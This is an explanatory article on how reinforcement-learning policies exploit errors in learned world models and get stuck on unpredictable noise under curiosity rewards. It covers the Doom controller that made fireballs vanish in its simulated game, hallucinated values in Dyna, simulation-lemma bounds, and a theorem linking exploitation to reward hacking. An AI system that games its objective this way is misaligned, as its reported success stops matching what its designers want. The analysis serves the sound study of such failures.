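# Policies that exploit learned world models and curiosity predictors

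## What do the policy and the predictor each try to achieve?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. Some agents contain two neural networks that train together. The policy chooses an action in each situation, and the predictor learns what those actions lead to. Engineers pair them for two purposes. The policy can practise inside the predictor's forecasts instead of in the real world, which saves time and avoids damaging machinery. Or the predictor's errors can serve as the policy's reward, so that the agent seeks out situations the predictor cannot yet predict well.

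A policy trained on a world model's forecasts tends to drift towards situations where the forecasts err in its favour, which is called model exploitation. A policy rewarded for forecast errors can get stuck watching something random that training can never make predictable, which is called the noisy-TV problem. Researchers have devised various defences against these failures. It is an open question how closely the defences resemble what evolutionary biologists call policing, in which members of a group act to remove the gain from selfish behaviour within it.

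### A robot in a maze

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti et al., 2026) uses a robot in a grid maze as a teaching example. The robot's state is the square it stands on, and its four actions are up, down, left and right. Each step earns a reward of −1 until the robot reaches an exit, where the reward is 0 and the run ends. The environment determines the next state from the current state and the action. In this grid a move always succeeds, but on a slippery floor the environment would give each possible next square a probability.

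The policy assigns each action a probability in each state. Training adjusts it to raise the expected return, which is the sum of rewards over time with later rewards discounted:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a three-move route to the exit has a return of −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 = −2.71, a five-move route has a return of −4.10, and wandering forever has a return of −10. The last return is finite because the weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1−γ), which is 10 here. This total is the effective horizon, roughly how many steps ahead rewards still count. At γ = 0.99, it is 100 steps.

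Policy gradients are a widely used family of training methods. After the robot runs the maze, the program adds up the return, and an update makes the actions from high-return runs more probable and those from low-return runs less probable. The update depends only on the size of the return, so it reinforces a high-scoring run in the same way whether the robot found a short cut or the scoring was faulty.

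### Practising in a model

A world model is a learned substitute for the environment, useful because real runs are slow and collisions wear out a robot. Gammelli and colleagues describe the basic procedure, which is to run some starting policy, record every transition (state, action, reward, next state), and train a network to predict next states as close as possible to the recorded ones. The survey *World Models* (2026) traces the idea to an early control system by Jürgen Schmidhuber, in which the controller had an extra module that learned to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions.

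Once the world model is trained, the policy can run without the maze. The policy picks an action, the model predicts the next square and the reward, the policy picks another action from the predicted square, and so on. The resulting sequence of states is called an imagined rollout. After the first step, every state the model receives as input is one it predicted.

*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) popularized the approach with deep networks. It describes a three-part agent for a car-racing game. One network compressed each video frame into 32 numbers, a second learned to predict the next 32 numbers from the current ones and the action, and a small controller chose how to steer. The first two networks were trained without the game's reward, on 10,000 runs by a driver acting at random. Only the controller was trained on reward, and it had 867 parameters, compared with nearly 4.8 million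 in the other two networks combined. In a later experiment with the game Doom, the controller trained entirely inside the model's simulation of the game, which the paper calls a "dream".

Dreamer, a more recent family of agents, keeps the division of labour but trains compression and prediction together. According to *DreamTest* (2026), one part of the model infers a compressed state from the agent's latest observation, while another learns to predict that state without the observation. In imagination, only the predicting part runs, producing a sequence of states with no new observations to check them against.

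The saving in real experience can be large. Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, used learned models to choose actions for a simulated running robot. Their method matched the final performance of two standard algorithms that use no model, with 8 times fewer samples than one and 125 times fewer than the other. (It searches for good action sequences with the model at each step, where Dreamer trains a policy network, but the dependence on the model is the same.)

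How much the world model can improve once the policy starts training depends on whether the agent can still collect data from the real environment. It can in online training but not in offline training. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes the offline setting as one in which another policy, possibly an unknown one, collected a dataset once, and the new policy is run in the real environment only after its training is complete. This is useful in medicine or self-driving cars, where trial and error is dangerous and old records are plentiful. The maze robot, for example, would learn from another robot's logs. Imagined rollouts can add any amount of data to those logs, but the model generates all of it, so the added data can't be used to discover that the model is wrong about a wall.

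### Three objectives

The networks' aims can be written in three lines, where f is the predictor, s is a state, a is an action and s′ is the real next state.

- **Predictor:** minimise the average of ‖f(s, a) − s′‖² over recorded real transitions.
- **Policy trained in a world model:** maximise the average of r̂₀ + γr̂₁ + γ²r̂₂ + … over imagined rollouts, where r̂ is predicted reward.
- **Curiosity policy:** maximise the average of e₀ + γe₁ + γ²e₂ + … over real runs, where e is the predictor's squared error ‖f(s, a) − s′‖² at that step.

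All three contain an average, and it matters what each one averages over. The predictor's average is over the records, so a low value means good predictions in the places the records cover. The policy's average is over the states that the policy itself brings about, which change as the policy changes and may come to have little in common with the records.

| | Policy trained in a world model | Curiosity policy |
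|---|---|---|
| What the predictor is paid for | Low error on real transitions | Low error on real transitions |
| What the policy is paid for | High predicted return | High prediction error |
| Where the policy acts while it trains | In imagined rollouts | In the real environment |
| Does its behaviour produce data that corrects the predictor? | Only if the policy also runs in the real environment, as online training allows; never in offline training | Yes, at every step |

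A policy trained in a world model learns to exploit the model's errors as a by-product, although its objective has no term for them. Suppose the model of the maze is right about every square but one, where it predicts a gap in a wall that leads straight to the exit. The robot that made the records rarely touched that wall, so the mistake barely affects the predictor's average loss. In imagined rollouts, however, the route through the gap has a better return than any real route, so training makes it more probable, as it would a real short cut. Gammelli and colleagues make the general point that optimisation naturally exploits inaccuracies where predicted performance is high but actual performance is not. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) distinguishes the model loss, which is the criterion used to train the model, from the model error, which is the model's difference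 from the true environment, judged by its effect on planning. The imaginary gap adds very little to the model loss but is a very large model error.

Curiosity methods exist because ordinary reward is often too rare to learn from. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) tests its method on a navigation task with nine connected rooms. The agent gets a reward of +1 only for finding a particular object, and even a perfect policy needs about 350 steps to reach it from the farthest room. An agent that moves at random will hardly ever collect that reward, and until it does, its policy has nothing to learn from. The paper therefore adds an intrinsic reward, which the agent generates for itself. A predictor forecasts learned features of the next image rather than its raw pixels, and the intrinsic reward is the predictor's squared error times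 a constant. The predictor is trained to reduce this error, while the policy is trained to take actions that increase it.

Rewarding the policy for the predictor's errors works fairly well as long as those errors can fall. When the robot enters a room it has never visited, the predictor does badly and the reward is high. Each step in the room gives the predictor a real example to learn from, so the error and the reward both fall, and another unvisited room then offers a higher reward. A curiosity policy therefore helps correct the predictor's errors by seeking them out, whereas a policy that exploits an imaginary gap in a wall corrects nothing until someone runs it in the real maze.

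### A coin and an unexplored room

Some prediction errors cannot be reduced. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) distinguishes two sources of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness. Even the best possible model of a coin toss, for example, can give only probabilities for heads and tails. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, such as not knowing whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may be exactly as unsure about that as about the coin, but can look the word up in a dictionary. In the maze, the robot has epistemic uncertainty about a room it has not entered.

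A coin can involve both uncertainty that more data reduces and uncertainty that remains. If we don't know whether the coin is fair, more tosses will help us find out. But *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) points out that if it is fair, we will still be only 50% certain about the next toss, however many we watch.

Squared error mixes the two together. Let heads count as 1 and tails as 0, let p be the true probability of heads, and let the predictor forecast a number q. The expected squared error is then

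(q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The first term, the epistemic part, shrinks with data, while the second, the aleatoric part, stays. A predictor that has seen a few lucky heads and forecasts 0.7 for a fair coin has an expected squared error of 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.29. After thousands of tosses, the error falls to 0.25 and stays there. If the predictor forecasts a 0.5 chance that the unexplored room contains an exit, its squared error is also 0.25, whether or not there is one. That error drops to 0 once the robot has looked and the predictor has learned the answer. Before the visit, though, a reward equal to the error is the same for the room and the coin. The usual illustration is a television showing static, which gave the noisy-TV problem its name.

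Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that whether uncertainty is reducible depends on what the learner can observe, since an extra measurement can remove uncertainty that more data of the same kind never would. For example, a door in the maze that opens at unpredictable moments is random for a robot that sees only its own square. If the door runs on a timer and the robot gets a clock, the robot can learn to predict when the door will open. Uncertainty is therefore aleatoric only relative to a description of the state.

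### Why several predictors are better than one

A network can learn to estimate the randomness in its data if it is trained to output both a mean and a variance for the next state. Chua and colleagues use networks of this kind, but they warn that the variance takes arbitrary values for inputs unlike the training data. A network may therefore output a very low variance for a room it has no data on, so measuring its lack of knowledge requires a different method.

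The usual tool is an ensemble, a set of predictors with the same design that are trained separately on the same task. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) proposed ensembles as part of a short procedure for estimating a network's uncertainty. Chua and colleagues trained five models, each on N transitions drawn at random with replacement from the original N, which leaves out more than a third of the originals and repeats others. According to *Deep Dynamics Models for Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2019), this resampling is unnecessary if each network starts from different random weights and receives the data in different batches.

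The ensemble's members make similar predictions near the training data because they are all trained to fit the same recorded transitions. Training doesn't penalise their errors away from that data, so their predictions there depend on how each network extrapolates. This varies with the network's starting weights and the order of its training data, which differ between members. The spread of their predictions, usually measured as a variance or standard deviation, is called ensemble disagreement and serves as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

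Suppose five predictors give the unexplored room probabilities of 0.1, 0.8, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.3 of holding an exit. Their average is 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.3. The same five predictors barely disagree about a fair coin they have seen tossed ten thousand times, because each gives heads a probability very close to 0.5. Disagreement within an ensemble can therefore separate the room from the coin, which squared error could not do.

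It does this only if the members differ where data are missing, and nothing in the method guarantees that. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a study of networks that stand in for engineering simulations, points out that measuring disagreement involves no comparison with the training inputs. Whether disagreement rises on unfamiliar inputs needs to be checked by experiment. Members that have converged on much the same solution will disagree little even when their shared answer is wrong. For example, five predictors of one design, trained on nearly the same logbook, may all predict that a long straight corridor continues past the point where the real one stops.

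## How does a policy come to exploit a learned world model?

A learned world model overestimates some returns and underestimates others. The model of the maze, for example, overrates routes through the imaginary gap, and it may also underrate routes through a real opening where it has an imaginary wall. These errors can cancel out on average for a route picked at random. But training favours the route with the highest predicted return, and a route is more likely to rank highest if the model has overrated it. Training also tends to pass over good routes that the model underrates.

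### The best of a hundred plans

Suppose a robot has 100 plans to choose from, each with a true return of 0. The model estimates each plan's return with an independent error drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The model has no overall bias, so the average of the 100 estimates is close to 0. But the robot carries out the plan with the highest estimate, which is about 2.5 on average, and receives a return of 0.

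The disappointment grows slowly with the number of plans. The best estimate averages about 1.5 for 10 plans, 3.2 for 1,000 and 3.9 for 10,000. Policy training makes a great many such comparisons, since every update shifts the policy towards behaviour that scored better in imagination. Similar policies share many of the same errors, so these exact figures don't apply to policy training, but the disappointment still grows with the number of comparisons.

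Choosing the plan with the highest estimate still helps when the plans' true returns differ. If the true returns also have a standard deviation of 1, the best estimate averages about 3.5, and the plan behind it has a true return of about 1.8. That is only half of what the model predicted, but much better than a random plan. Larger errors raise the best estimate and lower the true return of the chosen plan. If the standard deviation of the errors rises to 3, the best estimate averages about 7.9 and the true return about 0.8.

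### Leaving the training data

A model's errors are usually larger in some places than in others. Suppose that 90 of the 100 worthless plans in the earlier example stay in corridors that the records cover well, where the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1. The other 10 lead through rooms that the records barely cover, where the standard deviation is 1. The highest estimate is about 0.25 among the 90 familiar plans and about 1.5 among the 10 unfamiliar ones, so the robot picks an unfamiliar plan about 99 times in 100. It favors unfamiliar rooms because the errors there vary more, even though its objective doesn't reward visiting them.

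The states in imagined rollouts also change as the policy does. Levine and colleagues write d^π(s) for the distribution of states that a policy π visits. If training starts near the policy that made the records, d^π is close to the recorded distribution at first and the predictions are fairly good. A few flattering errors then pull the policy towards the edge of the data. Errors are larger there, so the next updates have bigger overestimates to select from, and the policy moves further out. (Within a single rollout, errors can also build up from step to step, because each prediction becomes the input to the next.)

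Distribution shift, a mismatch between training inputs and later inputs, occurs in many uses of machine learning, such as when a hospital applies a diagnostic model to a new group of patients. Those patients don't change in response to the model's mistakes, but the states in an imagined rollout do, because the policy adapts to whatever the world model predicts.

A search over actions can also exploit a learned world model, even without a policy network. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ibarz, Tan and colleagues, 2020) reviews a method in which a robot trains a video prediction model on its own experience, then searches for a sequence of actions whose predicted outcome comes closest to a goal set by a person. The robot learned to put an apple on a plate and fold shorts, but the search could exploit inaccuracies in the model and the reward function, which made performance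 inconsistent.

### The fireballs in Doom

The best-known example comes from the Doom experiment in Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models*. The agent stands on one side of a room while monsters on the other side shoot fireballs at it. Its score is the number of time steps it survives, up to a limit of 2,100, or about a minute. The task counts as solved if the average score over 100 consecutive runs exceeds 750.

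The agent had the same three parts as the car-racing one, and the data again came from 10,000 runs of random play. The compressing network, with about 4.4 million parameters, now reduced each frame to 64 numbers. The second network, with about 1.7 million parameters, learned to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the agent would die in the next frame. These predictions could fully replace the game because they supplied both the next observation and the end of the run. The controller, with just 1,088 parameters, trained only in this simulated game, using an evolution strategy that tries many variants of the controller and moves towards those that survive longest.

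In early attempts, training produced a controller whose movements kept the monsters from ever firing in some simulated runs. Its movements could also make a fireball vanish as it began to form. Movement has neither effect in the real game. *World Models* explains that such policies usually fail because they visit states far from the training data, where the model is wrong.

According to the paper, exploitation was also easier because the controller received the second network's hidden state as an input. The hidden state is a set of internal numbers that the network carries from one step to the next and uses to keep track of things such as fireballs in flight. Giving it to the controller was like letting a player read the game engine's memory as well as the screen. The controller's actions also fed back into the same network, so training could find movements that pushed the hidden state towards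 values that led to no fireball.

The experiment added randomness to the simulation to make exploitation harder. The second network outputs a mixture of probability distributions, called modes, which can represent different events, such as a monster firing or holding still. The simulation draws the next frame from this mixture, and a temperature setting controls how random the draw is. At a low temperature, the most likely outcome nearly always occurs. Above 1, the draws are more random than the network's own predictions. The table gives average scores with standard deviations, and the last column is the simulated score minus the real one.

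| Temperature | Score in the simulation | Score in the real game | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 | 1893 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 | 1864 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 | 277 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 | −174 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 | −21 |

The controller trained at a temperature of 0.10 played almost perfectly in the simulation but did slightly worse in the real game than a policy that acts at random, which scores 210 ± 108.

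*World Models* attributes the result in the top row to mode collapse. At a temperature of 0.10, the model's samples never switch to the mode in which a fireball forms, so the monsters fail to shoot whatever the agent does. Almost any controller survives in this simulation, and none practices dodging. The vanishing fireballs are better evidence that a policy can seek out a model's errors, because they depended on how the controller moved.

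Randomness helps because a trick like extinguishing a fireball works only if the model responds to certain movements in a specific way. When the response varies from run to run, the trick sometimes fails and its average score falls, whereas dodging works under a wide range of responses. Randomness also makes the simulation harder than the game, because fireballs take less predictable paths and the agent sometimes dies for no visible reason. This fits the result at 1.15, where the controller did better in the real game than in training. At 1.30 the simulation became too hard to learn much from, and the real score dropped, although it varied less between runs.

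The best temperature can be identified only from the real scores. An engineer who had only the simulated scores would have picked 0.10. Testing in the real game was easy here, but offline training doesn't allow it, so an engineer would have to choose a setting like this some other way.

### Where the name comes from

The problem predates its name, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) traces the idea back to control theory, citing Schneider's *Exploiting Model Uncertainty Estimates for Safe Dynamic Control Learning* (1996), among others. Schneider observed that the simplest way to use a learned model is to assume it is correct and plan with it. He proposed also using the model's uncertainty estimates to prevent catastrophic failures while the system learns. The "exploiting" in his title refers to an engineer's use of those estimates, nearly the opposite of the modern sense.

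By the early 2010s, researchers were writing about "model bias" and "compounding error". PILCO (2011), by Deisenroth and Rasmussen, trained controllers for tasks such as swinging up a pendulum. It used a Gaussian process, a statistical model that attaches an uncertainty to each prediction. *World Models* says that uncertainty estimates like these reduce exploitation somewhat but don't fully solve the problem.

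According to *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, interest grew as deep reinforcement learning spread and its demand for data made learned models attractive. In 2018, researchers including Kurutach and colleagues, who trained policies on ensembles of models, began to describe policies as "exploiting" regions where data were scarce. "Model exploitation" became a standard term only after Ha and Schmidhuber's paper and a 2019 paper by Janner and colleagues on when to trust a model. *RENEW* (2026) uses the term for artificially high returns that do not transfer to the true environment, and *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (2026) still describes exploitation as typical in practice.

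Roboticists have a name for much the same problem. They call it the sim-to-real gap when a controller that works in a simulator fails on a physical machine. They were already studying it in the 1990s, often with simulators written by hand. A policy can exploit a hand-written model as well as a learned one, if the model is wrong somewhere the policy can reach.

### States that cannot occur

A world model can also mislead a policy through its estimates of how good a state is. Dyna, a design that Richard Sutton introduced in 1990, mixes real and simulated experience. The agent stores a number Q(s, a) for each state and action, its estimate of the return from taking action a in state s and choosing the best actions afterwards. After each step it adjusts the estimate:

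Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here α sets the size of the adjustment, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state s′. The rule moves the old estimate towards the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Dyna applies the rule first to a real step and then to simulated steps. Each simulated step starts from a state the agent has visited, and the world model predicts the reward and the next state.

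*Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models* (Aminmansour, Jafferjee and colleagues, 2020) considers what happens when the model predicts a next state that cannot occur. The agent never visits that state, so real experience never corrects its estimated value, which depends on the initial estimates and on generalisation from other states. The update rule then copies this arbitrary number into the value of a real state. An earlier version, *Hallucinating Value*, called such states hallucinated states. The later version extends the term to real states that the agent rarely visits, because their values are nearly as arbitrary. Its hallucinated value hypothesis is that moving the values of real states towards the values of simulated ones impedes learning.

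The paper illustrates the idea with BorderWorld, a grid with a reward of 1 for entering the goal in the centre and 0 everywhere else. A border of squares that the agent can never enter surrounds the grid. In most squares, moving west lowers the agent's x-coordinate by one, so a network trained on such moves will probably predict the same beside the western edge and place the agent inside the border. If the discount factor is 0.9 and the border squares start with a value of 1, this simulated step pulls the value of walking into the border towards 0.9. If the goal is ten moves away, the true value of heading for it is 0.9⁹, or about 0.39, so the agent walks into the border instead.

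Aminmansour and colleagues tested this on a 42 × 42 grid, with 250,000 steps per run and 30 runs per algorithm. They built the border error into an otherwise perfect model and started all values at 1. Three of the algorithms moved the values of real states towards those of simulated ones. Their rewards rose slightly and then levelled off, and after 100,000 steps they gave high values to squares near the border, where there is no reward. Two other algorithms did much better. They used a backward model, which predicts states that might have come before a real one, so simulated states took their values from real states.

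BorderWorld was built to produce the failure, so it shows only that the failure is possible. The paper therefore also tested the algorithms on three standard tasks, using models trained on 100,000 recorded steps with no deliberate errors. In two of the tasks, Catcher and Puddleworld, the three vulnerable algorithms did worse than Q-learning, which applies the same rule to real steps alone, so simulated practice had hurt them. The results were less clear than in BorderWorld, though. In the third task, Cartpole, two of the three beat Q-learning. In Puddleworld, one of the backward algorithms also did worse than Q-learning, probably because it spread information about rewards too slowly. Hallucinated values are hard to measure directly in such tasks, so the results support the hypothesis but don't rule out other differences between the algorithms as the cause.

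Updating the model with new data during training helped only partly. The vulnerable algorithms still lagged in Catcher and Puddleworld, though the differences narrowed in Cartpole. Aminmansour and colleagues point out that new data correct overestimates better than underestimates. The agent goes towards states it overvalues and collects data that can expose the mistake, but it stays away from states it undervalues, so those mistakes can persist.

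### Measuring the gap

The usual sign of exploitation is a gap between predicted and real return. If Ĵ(π) is the return of policy π in the world model and J(π) is its return in the real environment, then

gap(π) = Ĵ(π) − J(π).

The last column of the Doom table is a gap of this kind, measured in time steps survived.

A model may be too optimistic about every policy, so a large gap doesn't by itself show that training steered the policy toward the model's errors. One way to tell is to compare the trained policy's gap with that of a policy never trained in the model. In the example of the hundred worthless plans, the gap averages 0 for a plan chosen at random and 2.5 for the plan with the best estimate, so all of it comes from selection. In the Doom model at a temperature of 0.10, no monster fires whatever the agent does, so a random policy would presumably survive most simulated runs too.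 A random policy lasts only 210 steps in the real game, so most of the gap would be there before any training.

A gap between predicted and real returns is not always harmful. If the model overestimated every policy's return by the same amount, the best policy would still rank first. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* therefore defines exploitation by ranking. A model is exploitable if it ranks one policy above another that does better in the real environment.

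*Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) describes an agent that imagines a few sequences of actions and adjusts them to raise their predicted return. It takes the first action of the best sequence, then plans again from the state it reaches. Exploitation would be unsurprising here because the agent optimises directly against a learned model. Spieler and Behnke checked for it by comparing predicted and actual returns for a version built on Dreamer in Acrobot Swingup, a task where the agent has to swing up a two-part pendulum. The differences were "quite small", which they took as an indication that the policy may not be exploiting the model. They suggest that the short planning horizon probably helped, and that replanning at every step may have compensated for errors.

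The check covered one task, with three training runs and ten test episodes for each. Spieler and Behnke caution that models of other environments may be less accurate. The agent's average return was also low, at 147, where the paper treats 1,000 as a perfect score. A small gap is less reassuring when there is so little return to overstate. In a separate test across several tasks, using a different base agent, more rounds of optimisation sometimes lowered performance, possibly because the model was inaccurate.

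Spieler and Behnke also studied Dog Run, a harder task in which the agent controls a simulated dog through 38 action variables. They compared the value estimates of TD-MPC2, another agent that plans with a learned model, with the average return over 100 real episodes. The estimates were too high early in training and too low by the end. Selecting for errors that inflate the estimates could explain the early overestimates but not the later underestimates, and they conclude that the problem may be more complex than systematic overestimation.

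## Can a world model be accurate enough to rule out exploitation?

A policy could not exploit a perfect world model, but learned models always contain some error. The further ahead a policy plans, the smaller the model's error must be, because small errors at each step can add up to a large error in the return.

### From one step to the whole return

Suppose that on a slippery square of the maze, a move to the right succeeds with probability 0.90 and otherwise leaves the robot where it is. If the model predicts a success probability of 0.88, it assigns 0.02 of the probability to the wrong square. This amount is the total variation distance between the real and predicted distributions. Let δ be the model's worst one-step error, which is the largest such distance over all states and actions. To keep the formulas short, suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the model predicts them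 correctly.

The simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh proved in 2002, converts δ into a limit on the error in return. If the same policy runs in the model and in the real environment, the two can disagree about at most δ of the probability after one step, 2δ after two steps and tδ after t steps. The expected reward at step t is then wrong by at most tδ, and discounting multiplies this by γᵗ. Adding up the steps gives, for every policy π,

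|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≤ δ(γ + 2γ² + 3γ³ + …) = δγ/(1−γ)².

If h is the effective horizon, the right-hand side equals δh(h − 1), so doubling a long horizon roughly quadruples the limit.

For long horizons the limit becomes absurd, since it exceeds the largest return that any policy could earn. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, traced the problem to the term tδ, which passes 1 after enough steps although a model cannot misplace more than all of the probability. They tracked the part that is still in the right place instead. At each step at least a share 1 − δ of it stays right, so the misplaced part after t steps is at most 1 − (1 − δ)ᵗ. With δ = 0.01, that is 63% after 100 steps rather than 100%. Their limit on the error in return is

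1/(1−γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1−δ)).

The table compares the two limits for δ = 0.01.

| Effective horizon | Largest possible return | Original limit | Lobel and Parr's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 |

No general limit can be lower, because some models reach this one. For example, a model might predict that a robot can stay forever on a square that gives a reward of 1 at every step, when in reality the floor has a 1% chance at each step of dropping it into a pit with no reward. At γ = 0.99, the predicted return is 100 and the real return is about 50.3. Lobel and Parr's proof uses a pair of two-state worlds of this kind.

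They also limit the harm from training in the model. Let π* be the best policy in the real environment and π̂ the best policy in the model. Then

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)].

The left-hand side is the real return lost by training in the model. The first bracket is how much the model underestimates the return of the best real policy, π*, and the second is how much it overestimates the return of the policy that training picked, π̂. The inequality holds because π̂ scores at least as well as π* in the model. Each bracket is at most the limit in the table, so the loss is at most twice that limit. At δ = 0.01 and a horizon of 10, the trained policy loses at most about 1.7 out of a possible 10. At a horizon of 100, it could lose 99.5 out of 100, so the bound guarantees almost nothing.

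*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) cites this quadratic growth as the reason some methods keep imagined rollouts short. *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, 2024) calls the same growth linear because it measures error relative to the largest possible return, which itself grows with the horizon. Jiang argues that methods that learn from single steps can't in general do better, and that many model-free methods do worse.

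Jiang attributes learned models' bad reputation for compounding errors to the usual training loss, which doesn't control the kind of error that the lemma needs to be small. Suppose a deterministic model predicts that the robot will be at 3.01 metres when it will really be at 3.00. The squared error is tiny, but the total variation distance is 1, the maximum, because the model gives no probability to the true position. A small squared error does guarantee a small error in the predicted return if neighbouring states have similar values, but at the top of a staircase, states a centimetre apart can have very different values.

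### Two models that rank policies differently

Exploitation, as *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines it, depends only on how a model ranks policies. Formally, two transition models, one of which may be the real environment, are exploitable relative to a set of policies if the set contains some π and π′ such that

J(π) > J(π′) and Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π).

Two models can avoid this in two uninteresting ways. One model may be trivial, meaning that every policy in the set has the same return under it, or the two may be equivalent, meaning that they rank all the policies identically. The paper proves that these are the only ways if the set of policies contains an open subset. This condition holds if the set has at least one policy for which every sufficiently small change to the action probabilities gives another policy in the set. The set of all policies that choose actions at random with adjustable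 probabilities meets the condition, but a list of ten fixed routes does not.

The proof compares the gradients of the real and predicted returns at each policy. A gradient is the direction of change that raises a return fastest. Suppose the robot moves right with probability x in one square and y in another. Raising x by 0.01 adds 0.03 to the real return and 0.01 to the predicted one. Raising y by 0.01 adds 0.01 to the real return and 0.03 to the predicted one. The gradients are therefore (3, 1) and (1, 3). Raising either probability increases both returns, but lowering x by 0.01 while raising y by 0.01 reduces the real return by 0.02 and increases the predicted return by 0.02. The policies before and after that change form an exploiting pair.

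A change of this sort exists wherever the two gradients point in different directions. To avoid exploitation, the gradients would have to point the same way throughout the open subset, so that the two returns rise and fall together. Each return is a ratio of two polynomials in the action probabilities, and the values of such a function in a small region determine its values everywhere else. So if the returns rise and fall together throughout the open subset, the two models must rank all policies the same way, which makes them equivalent.

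Discarding bad policies doesn't rule out exploitation, because the theorem also covers the set of policies whose returns come within any fixed margin of the best. It covers the set of nearly deterministic policies too, but it doesn't automatically cover the policies that a particular neural network can produce. A network with fewer weights than the environment has states cannot adjust its action probabilities independently in every state, so its policies contain no open subset, which the theorem requires. Those policies may still include an exploiting pair, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

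### Wrong rewards and wrong models

The definition adapts an earlier one for reward hacking, in which optimising an imperfect reward function leads to poor results by the true one. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders in the same environment. Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the robot's reward counts only the attic, it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer the two rooms. If the reward counts the attic and the bedroom, the rankings cannot reverse, because the one uncounted room is never worth more than a counted room.

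Skalse and colleagues proved that on any set of policies with an open subset, any two reward functions that are neither trivial nor equivalent form a hackable pair. Their proof relies on return being linear in reward, because return is the sum, over all states and actions, of the reward times the discounted number of visits. A transition model changes the number of visits, so it affects return in a more complicated way. The gradient argument works in both cases, so it also proves Skalse and colleagues' theorem.

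Every case of exploitation can be turned into a case of hacking. Suppose the real environment favours π and the model favours π′. Keep the real environment, and invent a reward that pays for whatever π′ does more often than π and charges for whatever it does less often. The invented reward favours π′ and the original reward favours π, so the two are hackable. (The invented reward need not resemble anything a designer would write, which makes this a mathematical link more than a practical one.)

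The reverse doesn't hold, because some changes to the reward reorder policies in ways that no error in the transition model could. Suppose one reward function gives a robot points for pressing a red button and another gives it points for pressing a blue button, regardless of where the robot is. Switching between these rewards reverses the ranking of a policy that always presses red and one that always presses blue. No error in the transition model could reverse that ranking, because neither policy's return depends on where the robot goes.

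For finite sets of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues show that almost any true reward has an unhackable alternative that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. Gradually changing the true reward into its negative produces one. Every pair of policies that the true reward distinguishes must reverse order during this change, and each pair must tie before it reverses. At the first tie, the changed reward gives equal value to two policies that the true reward distinguishes, but it puts no pair in the wrong order. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* points out that this result needs one extra condition, to prevent all the policies from tying at once.

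Transition models offer no such guarantee. Probabilities can't be negative, so a transition model can't be changed into its negative. The paper gives a counterexample with two states and three policies, in which one action in each state gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0. The first policy always takes the rewarded action, the second never does, and the third does so in only one of the states. Every possible transition model ranks the first policy highest and the second lowest, with the third in between, so the guarantee fails because no pair of models is non-equivalent. This is little cause for concern in itself, since a model that can't misrank the policies can't be exploited by them. Whether some simple condition would guarantee useful, unexploitable models on other finite sets of policies remains an open question.

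### How far ahead is it safe to plan?

A tiny misranking may not matter. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* therefore introduces a tolerance ε. Two models are ε-exploitable if one favours π over π′ by more than ε and the other favours π′ over π by more than ε. For that to happen, the models' disagreements about the two policies' returns must add up to more than 2ε, so at least one of them must exceed ε. If Lobel and Parr's limit is no greater than ε, this is impossible. The longest effective horizon at which the limit stays within ε is the safe horizon:

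H(ε, δ) = [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

With a tolerance of 1 and a worst-case error of 0.01, the square root is √400 = 20, so the safe horizon is (2 + 20)/2 = 11 steps. With an error of 0.0001, the square root is 200 and the safe horizon is 101 steps. Planning about ten times as far ahead therefore requires a model about a hundred times as accurate.

| Worst-case error δ | Safe horizon, tolerance 1 | Safe horizon, tolerance 5 |
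|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 4.2 | 10.3 |
| 0.01 | 11 | 25.4 |
| 0.001 | 32.6 | 73.7 |
| 0.0001 | 101 | 227 |

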